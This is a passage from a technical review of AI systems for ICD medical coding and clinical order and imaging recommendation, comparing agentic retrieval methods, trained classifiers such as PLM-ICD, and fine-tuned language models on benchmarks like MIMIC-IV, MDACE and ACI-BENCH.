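Code Like Humans and RAG-Coding always run their steps in the same order. Human coders go back and forth, for example returning to the index after reading a rule late in the process. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does better with the same freedom. They gave models tools for searching the alphabetical index and its special tables (for drugs, tumors and external causes), browsing the code hierarchy, checking an entry in the tabular list and reading the guidelines, and let the models decide which to use and when. The software rejected any code that had not come up in a search, which ruled out invented codes.

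In one example, a patient had pain in the lower right abdomen, and the discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Claude Opus 4.6 looked up both conditions, then opened the guideline on uncertain diagnoses, which tells hospital coders to report both as if confirmed. It did not code the high white cell count, treating it as part of the illness. It added sleep apnea from the patient's history, which the hospital's coders had not reported. The case took 14 tool calls and 80 seconds.

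Yock and colleagues compared this free agent with the published implementation of Code Like Humans, which follows a fixed order of steps, and with the same model working from memory. They used 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, chosen so that rare codes were well represented, and another set of 153 notes with injury or external cause codes. The table shows micro-F1 with Claude Opus 4.6. Rare codes occur up to 100 times in the MIMIC-IV training records, and common codes more than 1,000 times.

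| Codes | Code Like Humans | Free agent | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types, rare | 0.560 | 0.354 | 0.182 |
| All types, uncommon | 0.483 | 0.425 | 0.285 |
| All types, common | 0.607 | 0.577 | 0.498 |
| Injury and cause, rare | 0.010 | 0.276 | 0.142 |
| Injury and cause, uncommon | 0.027 | 0.363 | 0.249 |
| Injury and cause, common | 0.013 | 0.280 | 0.050 |

On the general set, the fixed order did best, by a wide margin for rare codes, but it almost completely failed on injuries. A broken hip after a fall needs a code for the fracture, one for the fall and one for the place where it happened, and the codes have to match on the stage of care. Code Like Humans searches only for phrases the model has copied from the note, and few physicians write a phrase that would lead to a place code. The free agent could search the external cause index directly and was prompted to look for the companion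 codes.

It still missed most of them. Depending on the type of code, 66% to 86% of the injury and cause codes it missed had never come up in any search. For these codes, the weak point is finding candidates, so a better check would not help.

On the general set, the main weakness was choosing among the codes found. Opus 4.6 came across about 67,000 codes in 150 notes and submitted 2.8% of them, of which just over half were right. Looking codes up in the tabular list did little to separate right from wrong, since most of the wrong codes had passed that lookup. Tools mainly improved precision, as the official documents did in RAG-Coding. On rare codes, Opus 4.6's precision rose from 0.13 without tools to 0.32 with them, while recall rose from 0.32 to 0.40.

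The six models that Yock and colleagues tested made an average of 59 to 87 tool calls per note and took 1.5 to 6 minutes. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 finished every note. The other four failed to finish 6% to 18% of the notes, and in those cases the software submitted whatever codes they had collected by then.

### Separate critics and a commercial successor

If the gains come from checking, a specialist model could do it. *ICDAGENT* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a coding agent with a critic. The coding agent proposes codes and a reason for each, and the critic reviews and corrects the reasons. Yin and colleagues trained the critic by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward depends on the quality of the reasoning, so that the critic learns to tell sound justifications from faulty ones. GPT-4.1 had no such training when it reviewed its own codes.

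*LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026), from the US health services company Optum, tries a cheaper way to improve the critic. GPT-5 serves as both a coder, which proposes codes, and a judge (the critic), which reviews them. The system first codes 25 notes that already have reference codes and writes a short lesson from each mistake. Lessons about missed codes go into the coder's prompt, and lessons about wrong codes go into the judge's.

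On 250 other notes from MIMIC-IV, the lessons raised ICD-10 precision from 36.1% to 40.3% and lowered recall from 48.0% to 44.8%. F1 rose by one point, which could be due to chance. The judge became stricter, and the coder did not find enough new codes to make up for it. A hospital worried about billing for unsupported diagnoses might accept lower recall for higher precision, but the system was not more accurate overall.

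Corti now sells a successor to Code Like Humans, called Symphony, and the only results for it come from the company. Symphony keeps the four steps, but Edin and colleagues describe the additions only in general terms, as more prior knowledge and stronger reasoning and search, so it is hard to tell what produced the improvement. With answers limited to each test's own codes, Symphony had a micro-F1 of 0.58 on MDACE and 0.74 on ACI-BENCH, the set of outpatient notes that Yuan and colleagues used. The best earlier systems were Oracle's MedDCR on MDACE, at 0.51, and a version of Claude that AWS had fine-tuned on ACI-BENCH, at 0.58 on that dataset.

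Those margins are less reliable than they look. Edin and colleagues took the competing systems' scores from other papers instead of rerunning the systems. On MDACE, they also joined all the notes from a hospital stay into one document because they found that single notes often lacked the evidence for a code. Earlier researchers had scored the notes separately. The comparison also leaves out KREL, which reached 0.70 on ACI-BENCH with the much older GPT-4o.

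The tests on private data are more informative, because Corti ran both systems itself and allowed the full code list. *Symphony for Medical Coding* reports that Symphony scored 32.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 18.1 on notes from a neurology department in the UK's National Health Service, which uses a different version of ICD-10. For CPT procedure codes in a US emergency department, the scores were 40.2 and 20.8. Some of the remaining error in the UK test may come from the reference codes, because Corti found that the hospital's coders often chose a broad code where the note supported a more precise one.

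Symphony also marks the passage in the note that supports each code, so a human reviewer can check the codes much faster than with a list alone. On MDACE, it supplied a passage for 98.9% of its correct codes, and 73.7% of those passages overlapped with ones that the professional coders had marked.

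## Models trained on codes as an alternative to lookup

The older approach to automatic coding trains a model on a hospital's archive of past notes, each with the codes its staff assigned for billing. This approach needs no code book. The usual model for comparison is PLM-ICD, which Huang, Tsai and Chen published in 2022. It trains on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reads each note once. On common codes, it still outperforms agents that make dozens of tool calls per note.

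### How PLM-ICD reads a note

PLM-ICD starts from RoBERTa, a relative of the language model BERT. RoBERTa converts each token into a vector that reflects the words around it, rather than generating text. PLM-ICD uses a version already trained on biomedical papers and MIMIC notes. RoBERTa accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so PLM-ICD splits long notes into pieces.

The next step, label-wise attention, searches the note separately for each code. Training produces a vector u for every code, which works as a search pattern. The software compares u with the vector h of each token and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. In simplified form:

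weight of token i = exp(u · hᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(u · hⱼ) over all tokens j)

If the three tokens of a note have u · h values of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. For I50.23, acute on chronic systolic heart failure, training should put most of the weight on tokens such as "HFrEF". The software averages the token vectors using these weights, then uses a second set of learned numbers for that code to turn the average into a score between 0 and 1. PLM-ICD assigns every code that scores above a threshold, which Yock and colleagues set at 0.45.

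Label-wise attention, which scores every code on its list and so can't skip one, probably explains much of PLM-ICD's strength. Motzfeldt and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 7,500 MIMIC-III notes and the 50 most common codes. When the model wrote its codes as text, its micro-F1 was 0.40. With label-wise attention instead of text output, it reached 0.71, the same as PLM-ICD.

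PLM-ICD can assign only codes from its training notes. The version that Gan and colleagues tested covers about 16,000 codes, a fifth of ICD-10-CM.

### PLM-ICD against the retrieval systems

Motzfeldt and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both compared PLM-ICD with their own systems on the MDACE records.

| Test records | PLM-ICD: micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Retrieval system | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
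| MDACE, about 1,000 codes | 0.48 | 0.25 | Code Like Humans, Qwen3-235B | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| MDACE, about 16,000 codes | 0.53 | 0.30 | RAG-Coding, GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| MDACE-2025, about 16,000 codes | 0.48 | 0.26 | RAG-Coding, GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

PLM-ICD scored higher on the original MDACE records in Gan and colleagues' study than in the other, despite the longer list. This may be because they also trained it on MDACE's own training notes and pooled the codes from all notes in a hospital stay.

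On 1,000 codes, the trained model PLM-ICD had a higher micro-F1 than the retrieval system Code Like Humans but a lower macro-F1, so it did better on common codes and worse on rare ones. PLM-ICD has about 340 million parameters, and the model used in that version of Code Like Humans has roughly 700 times as many.

RAG-Coding's lead of 0.02 over PLM-ICD on 16,000 codes is too small to mean much with 61 hospital stays. PLM-ICD had higher precision (0.54 against 0.48), while RAG-Coding had higher recall (0.64 against 0.53). To make the comparison fairer, Gan and colleagues discarded any RAG-Coding answer outside PLM-ICD's list. RAG-Coding led only when it used GPT-5, and it scored between 0.43 and 0.52 with the four other language models they tried.

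RAG-Coding's clearest advantage over PLM-ICD was on the records that a certified coder had recoded under the 2025 rules. The coder assigned an average of 14.8 codes per stay, up from 11.1, and many of the additions were for symptoms and patient history. PLM-ICD was trained on older records, and its recall fell from 0.53 to 0.39. RAG-Coding had access to the current tabular list and guidelines, and its recall fell less, from 0.64 to 0.55. This advantage again depended on GPT-5. With the other four models, RAG-Coding scored 0.36 to 0.46, below PLM-ICD's 0.48, even though it had the current rules.

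### Common codes and familiar records

PLM-ICD learns separate parameters for each code, so it needs training examples of each one. If a code appears in five of the roughly 122,000 ICD-10 discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, the model can reduce its training error by almost never assigning it.

Yock and colleagues compared PLM-ICD with Code Like Humans, running on Claude Opus 4.6, on 150 MIMIC-IV notes. On rare codes, PLM-ICD had a micro-F1 of 0.227 and Code Like Humans 0.560. The scores were 0.471 and 0.483 on uncommon codes, and 0.656 and 0.607 on common ones. Common codes made up 61% of the reference codes even though the researchers had built the sample to include rare ones, so PLM-ICD's lead on common codes matters for most of a hospital's coding.

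PLM-ICD also did surprisingly well on injuries and their causes, where Code Like Humans scored almost zero. On the common codes of this type, it scored 0.435, compared with 0.280 for the free agent with Opus 4.6. The hospital's coders add the place of an accident because the guidelines require it, and a model trained on their work has probably learned to add it too.

The tests favor PLM-ICD in two ways. The MDACE records come from the same Boston hospital as its training notes, so it has already learned which codes that hospital tends to use. Also, public MIMIC-IV data contain only the discharge summary, while the coders read the whole chart, so some reference codes have no support in the text. A trained model can guess such codes from the conditions that usually accompany them, and it gets credit when it is right. An agent that requires evidence in the note is marked down for leaving them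 out. Motzfeldt and colleagues add that PLM-ICD might itself have done better with fewer unsupported codes in its training data.

A test on records from elsewhere gives some idea of how much this familiarity helps. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained PLM-ICD on MIMIC-IV, MDACE and a small number of ACI-BENCH outpatient notes, then compared it with other systems on the full code list. The table gives micro-F1 out of 100. GKI-ICD is a version of PLM-ICD with added knowledge about the codes, and ICDAGENT is a trained 8-billion-parameter language model.

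| System | MDACE | ACI-BENCH |
|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 54.8 | 21.0 |
| GKI-ICD | 54.5 | 42.6 |
| ICDAGENT | 50.9 | 46.6 |
| Code Like Humans, GPT-5 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| MedCodER, GPT-5 | 40.0 | 62.0 |

The ranking on ACI-BENCH is the reverse of the ranking on MDACE. PLM-ICD found 65% of the ACI-BENCH reference codes, but only 12.5% of the codes it assigned were right, so it returned about five codes for every reference code. It was trained mostly on long hospital stays with a dozen or so diagnoses each, and it probably kept assigning codes at that rate for short outpatient visits.

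The MDACE column may be the better guide for a hospital that trains a model on its own archive, since that model would benefit from the same familiarity. The ACI-BENCH column is closer to what customers would see from a company selling one model to many clinics.

### Teaching a language model the code list

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on examples of one task. The most direct way to apply it to medical coding is to train the model on the code book itself. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, trained GPT-4o mini and three small Llama models on all 74,260 ICD-10-CM codes and their descriptions. Before fine-tuning, the Llama models gave the correct code for a description less than 1% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 3% of the time. Afterward, the Llama models were correct almost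 99% of the time and GPT-4o mini 97% of the time.

The researchers trained and tested the models on the same list, so these scores show that a model can memorize it. Accuracy dropped when the input differed from the list. When the test reordered the words of a description, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 36% right and the 8-billion-parameter model 78%. When one phrase contained several conditions, no model got more than 11% right. On full hospital notes, the Llama models' accuracy was practically zero.

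A second round of training on abbreviations, typing errors, reordered wording and multiple conditions fixed most of this. The smallest Llama model then got 98% of the multiple-condition phrases right. On real notes, its first code was right 69.2% of the time and in the right category 87.2% of the time. These figures measure the precision of the model's first answer and leave out the codes it missed, so they aren't comparable with F1 scores.

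Hou and colleagues reviewed 535 wrong codes from 200 notes. In 42% of cases, nothing in the note supported the code, and in another 38% the note lacked details that the code requires. Errors involving coding rules, such as the rule about hypertension with chronic kidney disease, made up 12%. In the remaining 8%, the model misread the context, for example by coding past cervical cancer as current.

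Cook and colleagues trained on invented patient records to avoid exposing real ones. A language model wrote each note around a randomly chosen code. Software then searched for candidate codes for each part of the note, and a language model picked among them, so the training labels themselves came from a lookup system.

Llama 3 70B's F1 of 0.70 after this training was measured on test notes made in the same way. When clinical experts checked the labels on 100 of the synthetic charts, F1 was only 0.44, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.32. The precision may be somewhat too low, because the experts could accept or reject existing labels but apparently could not add codes the process had missed. The model also lost some general medical knowledge in fine-tuning, as its average score on nine medical question sets fell from 82.9% to 79.9%.

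### Fifty codes or the full list

Many studies of trained models use only the 50 most common codes. *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction* (Singh, Torres and colleagues, 2026) reports that the notes it drew from MIMIC-IV averaged 13.2 codes each from the full list and 5.3 from the top 50. So a system could score perfectly on the top 50 and still miss more than half of a patient's codes.

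Wang and colleagues ran both versions of the test with the same models, comparing PLM-ICD with Qwen3-4B at successive stages of training. The table gives their MIMIC-IV results out of 100.

| Model | 50 codes: micro-F1 | Full list: micro-F1 | Full list: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 73.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, best prompt | 11.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 73.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
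| After reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with hints | 73.4 | 58.7 | 21.2 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the reference codes for each note, one token at a time. This stage gave by far the biggest gain, partly because it taught the model to put its codes in the required format.

Reinforcement learning then trains on whole answers. The model writes eight code lists for the same note, and software computes the F1 of each. Each list then gets an advantage:

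advantage = (F1 of the list − average F1 of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight

Training makes lists with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This added 6.6 points on MIMIC-IV and 10.7 on the older MIMIC-III with the full set of codes, but one point or less with 50 codes. In the last stage, the researchers told the model during training which codes it had previously missed, but gave it no such hints in the test. This helped slightly, mainly on macro-F1.

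Wang and colleagues conclude that tests based on prompting alone understate how well language models can code. The evidence is strong for small models, but the size of their improvement after training is weaker evidence about large models, which can already code to some extent without it. PLM-ICD also kept its lead on the "full" code list, which leaves out codes with fewer than ten training examples, where trained models do worst.

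Models that write out ICD codes may struggle partly because of the codes' form. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) trains a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to write "semantic IDs", which software then converts to ICD codes. On MIMIC-IV, this raised micro-F1 from 53.4 to 56.4 and macro-F1 from 6.3 to 8.1. The low macro-F1 suggests that rare codes remain the main weakness.

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to move through the code hierarchy. At each level, the model calls a tool that lists the branches below its current choices, then selects the ones that the note supports. The software rejects any branch that the tool didn't list, so the model can't invent a code. A complete path takes five to seven levels. The method is in effect Boyle and colleagues' tree search with training added.

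Singh and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 0.709 on 50 codes and 0.527 on 15,761. On the longer list, their best model beat LAAT, an older design and the strongest conventional classifier, by 0.044. PLM-ICD's macro-F1 on that list was only 0.002, which is suspicious because Wang and colleagues measured 0.237 for it on MIMIC-IV. Singh and colleagues trained on 5,000 of the 122,197 available notes. If the classifiers were trained on a similar number, they had hardly any examples of most codes. The result is therefore better evidence that the tree helps when training data are scarce than that it beats a fully trained PLM-ICD.

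Adding 3,000 training notes to the first 2,000 was the only change that consistently helped Singh and colleagues' model. Reinforcement learning on the same 3,000 notes did no better than more supervised training. Singh and colleagues tried reinforcement learning only on the 50-code list, where Wang and colleagues also found little benefit, so the two studies may not conflict.

### Learning from short phrases

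Both PLM-ICD and the fine-tuned language models have to work out which words in a long note justify each code. Zhang and colleagues simplified the task by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200,000 pairs of a short phrase and its code. A larger language model extracted some of the phrases from MIMIC-IV notes, and others came from the alphabetical index and the tabular list. For codes with too few phrases, the larger model wrote new ones based on those of neighboring codes, then checked that each sounded natural and contained the details that distinguish its code.

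The small model then learned to code complete notes from 248 examples, with more phrases mixed in so that it would retain what it learned in the first stage. It scored 57.2 on MDACE and 67.3 on ACI-BENCH, higher than every system in the earlier table. Training took 22 hours on one GPU. Training the same Llama model on about 120,000 complete notes took 252 hours, and it scored 47.0 and 47.9. The small model also quotes the words behind each code, and 74.5% of its quotations on MDACE overlapped with the passages that professional coders had marked.

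Much of the improvement came from the phrases. With the 248 notes alone, the model scored 43.9 on MDACE. Adding the first set of phrases raised the score to 48.9, the newly written ones raised it to 53.7, and the checks raised it to 57.2. Scores also improved on codes that appeared in none of the 248 notes.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their model with two of the strongest retrieval systems, RAG-Coding with GPT-5, which reached 0.54 on MDACE, and KREL, which reached 0.70 on ACI-BENCH. The studies may have prepared the records differently, so it is fair to say only that a small trained model performs about as well as the best retrieval systems. The small model can also run on a hospital's own computers.

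### What a new edition costs

Code Like Humans and RAG-Coding need only the new code book and guidelines each October, but PLM-ICD needs new training examples. When the single code for plantar fasciitis became three in October 2026, a classifier trained on earlier records had not learned any of the new codes. It would go on assigning the old one until the hospital collected notes coded under the new edition and retrained it. The hospital could convert old labels by hand only where the notes record which foot hurt.

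Training on phrases or descriptions should make updates easier, because a new code's official title is available before the code is assigned to any patient. A team using Zhang and colleagues' method could write phrases for the new codes and repeat the 22 hours of training, but nobody has yet tested this on a real annual update. Reinforcement learning on the full list takes longer, about 160 hours on four GPUs in Wang and colleagues' study. Rule changes are harder to teach than new codes because they alter which conditions qualify for coding, and Cook and colleagues warn that a trained model may need continuous validation as guidelines change.

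Retrieval systems cost more for each patient instead, since an agent can spend minutes on a note that PLM-ICD scores in one pass.

### Combining training with lookup

One way to combine the two approaches is to give a classifier the code book's vocabulary during training. The system in *CoLa-ICD* learns from official descriptions, synonyms from the Unified Medical Language System (a thesaurus that links medical vocabularies) and terms that a language model wrote. Adding the synonyms and generated terms to the descriptions raised micro-F1 on rare MIMIC-IV codes from 0.155 to 0.204. The overall score was 0.600.

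Wang and colleagues propose instead that a classifier supply a long list of candidate codes for a language model to check. Yock and colleagues tested a similar approach by adding PLM-ICD to their agent's tools. This helped GPT-5.2, which came across only 49% of the rare codes in its searches without it, but made Claude Opus 4.6 worse on rare codes. Without PLM-ICD, Opus 4.6 ran about 35 index searches per note and came across 59% of the rare codes. With it, the model searched 31% less and instead checked PLM-ICD's suggestions, which are weakest for rare codes. On injury and cause codes, PLM-ICD lowered both models' scores for rare and uncommon codes and did not improve them for common ones.

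The prompt may be partly to blame, because it told the agent to call PLM-ICD first, treat the suggestions as its main checklist and submit each one unless the note clearly contradicted it. An agent that searched the index before calling PLM-ICD might keep the benefit of its own searches, but Yock and colleagues did not test that order.

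## Retrieval for choosing tests and treatments

Physicians also have to decide what each patient needs, and code books don't help with that. Suppose a doctor tells a patient with swollen legs, "Let's check your kidneys and get an ultrasound of your heart." Three programs could help, each using different material. One could write down the two orders from the conversation as the doctor speaks. Another could have suggested them beforehand from the patient's symptoms and history, using medical guidelines or similar patients. A third could search the hospital's catalogue for the matching entries, such as a basic metabolic panel for the kidneys.

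### Writing down spoken orders

Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, tested models on 100 simulated consultations containing 255 orders for drugs, laboratory tests, scans and follow-up visits. For each order, the model had to give a short description, the type, the reason and the lines of the transcript in which the doctor placed it. GPT-4o found the orders with an F1 of 68.2 out of 100 without examples, and the highest score for any model was 69.2. Some of the missed orders were laboratory tests. Doctors tend to name several together, and the models sometimes merged them into one order.

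Seventeen teams worked on the same task in the 2025 MEDIQA-OE competition. *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025* (Karim and Uzuner, 2025) reports that the best team averaged 60.2 across the four fields. That team scored 81.5 for the type of order but only 29.5 for the reason, which doctors often leave unsaid.

Balachandran, Durgapraveen and colleagues (2025) found in *EXL Health AI Lab at MEDIQA-OE 2025* that adding steps made the results worse. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, got an average score of 0.436 when given one worked example. It scored 0.277 with ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning, acting and checking the result, and 0.111 with a chain of four "agents" with separate roles. The 27-billion-parameter version also did better with one example (0.549) than with ReAct (0.370). The researchers found that the model sometimes invented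 connections between parts of the conversation when it used the longer procedures. The transcript already contained everything the model needed, so the extra steps added no new information.

### Finding the entry in a local list

These tests score a description such as "lisinopril 10 mg daily" only on the words it shares with the reference. They don't check whether the software could find that entry in a hospital's order catalogue.

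The closest test of catalogue matching in this work uses nurses' observations instead of orders. Nurses record findings in a flowsheet, a table with hundreds or thousands of rows that each hospital defines. The table is too long for most models' input, so Corbeil and colleagues split a nurse's dictation into segments, used cosine similarity to fetch the most similar rows for each segment, and had a model fill them in. On 149 dictations from three hospitals, GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 of 88.5.

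The software could also fetch earlier dictations with their correct rows and add them to the prompt as examples. These examples raised GPT-4.1's score to 92.4 and GPT-4o mini's from 81.5 to 89.1. They show the model how nurses word a particular row, much as the everyday phrases in the ICPC-2 index did for family doctors. The study did not test the software without the row search, so the search's contribution is unknown.

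A nurse who dictates a pulse rate names the row almost word for word, which makes the system's task easier. An ordering system may lack this advantage, because a doctor might say "check your kidneys" without naming a test.

### How CAREAgent chooses orders

Most benchmarks for ordering, including CliBench, require only the names of tests and drugs. *CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter task, in which the system must produce complete orders from a patient's current findings and earlier treatment. A drug order needs a name, dose, route, frequency, number of days, reason and priority, from P1 (within five minutes) to P6 (within a day). An order for a test, an operation or nursing care has a type instead of a dose and route.

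CAREAgent assesses the patient's condition, determines the diagnosis and its severity, drafts orders, and checks the orders for conflicts before ranking them by urgency. The model can call two tools at any of these four stages. One searches 250 guidelines, papers and textbooks dated 2009 to 2023, and the other calculates 13 standard clinical scores and formulas, such as the Wells score for a blood clot in the lung.

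In one published example, a patient had a heart attack and a hip broken in a fall. In the first stage, the model requested the HEART score, which doctors use to judge whether chest pain is likely to signal a heart problem. The record gave no age, so the calculator assigned zero points for age. It also scored the heart tracing as normal and returned a total of 3, which means low risk, with a note that the doctor could consider sending the patient home. In the second stage, the model disregarded this result because the heart attack was already confirmed, and it searched for advice on blood thinners around hip surgery. The final list had seven orders, including two top-priority anti-clotting drugs, a blood pressure drug, a bundle of blood tests and measures to prevent another fall.

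To train the system, Hou, Huai and colleagues first ran an agent with the same stages and tools on patient records and kept the runs that passed checks on format, orders and reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, learned to reproduce 21,971 of these runs. It then went through reinforcement learning on 3,509 harder cases, with this reward:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.6 × answer

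Each part scores +1 if it passes and −1 if it fails, so a well-formatted answer with sound reasoning and wrong orders gets 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.2. A language model judged the reasoning and the orders.

The table shows F1 out of 100 on two public sets of records, MedChain and ClinicalBench, and a third set from one hospital's emergency department. CAREAgent trained on other records from MedChain and the emergency department, but on none from ClinicalBench.

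| System | MedChain | Emergency department | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 21.84 | 14.53 | 13.78 |
| ReflecTool | 29.91 | 21.27 | 26.81 |
| MDAgents | 30.30 | 19.79 | 29.77 |
| MedResearcher-R1 | 30.31 | 21.19 | 31.00 |
| CAREAgent | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |

CAREAgent has the highest score in every column, but its lead over the best rival on ClinicalBench, MedResearcher-R1, is under one point. CAREAgent found more of the reference orders (a recall of 40.0 against 33.6) but also proposed more wrong ones (a precision of 32.5 against 37.5). Its 18-point lead over ReAct mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the training, because ReAct ran on Qwen2.5-7B without the additional training.

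### Did the tools help?

Hou, Huai and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | MedChain | Emergency department | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 24.72 | 19.11 | 14.09 |
| Without the four stages | 25.57 | 17.92 | 17.49 |
| Without either | 24.86 | 21.66 | 16.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 28.22 | 19.56 | 17.68 |
| After supervised training | 29.99 | 23.24 | 28.29 |
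| After reinforcement learning as well | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |

The paper compares the first row with the last and credits the tools with a gain of 7 points on MedChain. The same comparison on ClinicalBench would give almost 18. But the paper does not say whether the version without tools had received the training. That version's scores suggest that it had not, because it did worse than the untrained model on all three sets of records. A trained model should retain what it learned about drugs and tests even without its search engine.

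If the first row does describe an untrained model, it should be compared with the fourth row. On that comparison, the tools add about 3.5 points on MedChain and ClinicalBench and half a point on the emergency department's records, while training adds about 14 points on ClinicalBench. Alternatively, the trained model may have done badly without the tools because it had learned to rely on them, in which case the drop is weak evidence of how much the tools' information helped. Training the same model on the same records with no tools would settle the question.

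### What the judge accepted

The F1 near 32 also depends on what counted as a match. Another language model, Qwen3-Next with 80 billion parameters, compared each proposed order with the reference list. Its prompt allowed synonyms, drugs with an equivalent effect and suitable supporting treatments. In the prompt's example, cefazolin matches cefuroxime. These antibiotics belong to the same family, but a pharmacist could not simply substitute one for the other. A language model also judged the orders during reinforcement learning, so CAREAgent may have adapted to that kind of judging, which most of its rivals had no chance to do.

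On ClinicalBench, CAREAgent got 56% of drug names right but only 17% of doses and 22% of frequencies. MDAgents, which had no special training, did better on doses, at 22%. A hospital could not carry out most of these orders as written, although the project's purpose was to produce orders ready to carry out. F1 scores ranged from 54 for operations to 10 for nutrition, with 37 for drugs and 29 for laboratory tests.

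The reference orders also have problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 extracted them from the records, and clinicians who labeled a sample of 100 cases themselves agreed with it only moderately well (a kappa of 0.64 on MedChain and 0.71 on ClinicalBench, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the patient with the heart attack and broken hip, the reference lists eight tests and scans but no drugs, so aspirin, a standard treatment for a heart attack, doesn't match anything on it.

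A clinician who rated 100 of the systems' answers preferred CAREAgent to ReflecTool and MDAgents for completeness, feasibility, accuracy and safety. This rating has some value because a person can give credit for a sensible order that is missing from the record, but it is one person's opinion.

### Looking up the official criteria for scans

Guidelines can reduce the choice of a test to naming the patient's situation. The American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria rate each possible scan for a listed clinical situation as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate. If a model can name the situation, software can look up the recommended scan. Doctors seldom rely on the criteria themselves. In one survey, 2 of 126 physicians used them as their main resource when choosing a scan.

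Pambudi and Menolascina (2025), in *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines*, built a shortlist system for the task. Its index holds 1,105 situations, such as "Child with isolated nystagmus. Initial imaging." A doctor might describe nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes, only as "6 year old boy with rapid eye movement". ColBERT, the word-by-word search model that Kwan used for diagnosis codes, retrieves the ten closest situations. A language model picks one, and the software returns every scan rated as usually appropriate for it in the criteria.

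With GPT-4.1 making the choice, the system returned exactly the right set of scans in 81% of test cases, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1 without the search. The ten search results included the right situation 93.9% of the time, so by the shortlist formula the model chose correctly in about 86% of those cases. With the search, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma reached 75%, far above GPT-4.1 without it.

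Training ColBERT for this task raised the share of cases where its top ten results included the right situation from 69.9% to 93.9%. A plain keyword search reached 35%. A language model wrote the training material, which consisted of eight invented patient descriptions for each situation.

Two features of the test make the gap between 14% and 81% larger than a doctor would see in practice. An answer scores only if the whole set of scans matches the official one, so a model that recommends an ultrasound where the criteria accept either an ultrasound or an MRI gets no credit. F1, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The test patients were also synthetic, and the search had been trained on other descriptions of the same situations, because the training data covered every situation in the index. Real notes are longer and less tidy, and the researchers say the system may need changes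 to handle them.

### Testing the criteria on real patients

*Evidence Is All You Need* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with broader categories. Its model reads a one-sentence summary of a patient and picks one of 224 topics from the same criteria, and software then looks up the scan for that topic. The test set, RadCases, has 1,599 summaries from exam questions, journal case reports, synthetic cases and the Boston hospital's discharge notes. Two medical students, supervised by a radiologist, labeled each summary with a topic.

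Having the model name the topic first worked much better than asking it for a scan directly. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised the accuracy of the chosen scan by at least 40% on each of the five sources and reduced both unnecessary and missed scans. Even a wrong topic often led to the right scan. For example, the model might confuse blunt trauma with a penetrating wound, but both topics call for the same series of X-rays.

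Yao and colleagues also tried retrieving passages from the written guidelines to help the model pick the topic. They compared this with step-by-step reasoning, labeled examples and, for Llama 3, fine-tuning. Retrieval was not the most effective method for either model. Claude improved most with step-by-step reasoning, by up to 17%, and Llama 3 70B with labeled examples, by up to 9%. Passages on the evidence for different scans may not help a model much in recognizing a kind of patient. Looking up the scan for each topic in a fixed table did help.

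That table has a weakness, because one topic can cover patients with different needs. The criteria split suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, into four situations. A patient at low risk with a negative blood test needs no scan, while a patient at high risk needs one. The researchers kept only one situation per topic and chose the high-risk one here, so their system would recommend a scan for the low-risk patient too. Pambudi and Menolascina's index keeps the situations separate. Neither system can help patients the criteria don't cover, and Yao and colleagues left such patients out of their test.

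They then compared the models with clinicians on 141 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, with a radiologist and the two students deciding which scans were best. Claude's accuracy was 40.8%, the clinicians' was 39.0% and Llama 3's was 33.3%, and the differences could be due to chance. Claude ordered more scans per patient than the clinicians (1.74 against 1.40) but missed a needed scan in 13.7% of cases, compared with 6.0% for the clinicians. The difference in missed scans was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066), but in a test of 141 patients that is weak evidence that the two are equal. The models and the clinicians also chose very different scans. On a scale where 1 means identical orders, agreement was 0.52 between Claude and Llama 3 but only 0.13 between Claude and the clinicians.

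The strongest part of the study is a randomized experiment with 23 medical students and 7 emergency medicine residents. Each ordered scans for 50 simulated patients at about one patient a minute, choosing from an alphabetical menu of 1,150 scans. For a random half of the patients, the screen showed Claude's recommendation. Participants chose correctly 15.8% of the time without the advice and 25.0% with it. The estimated gain, adjusted for case difficulty and differences between participants, was 8.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.2 to 14.0).

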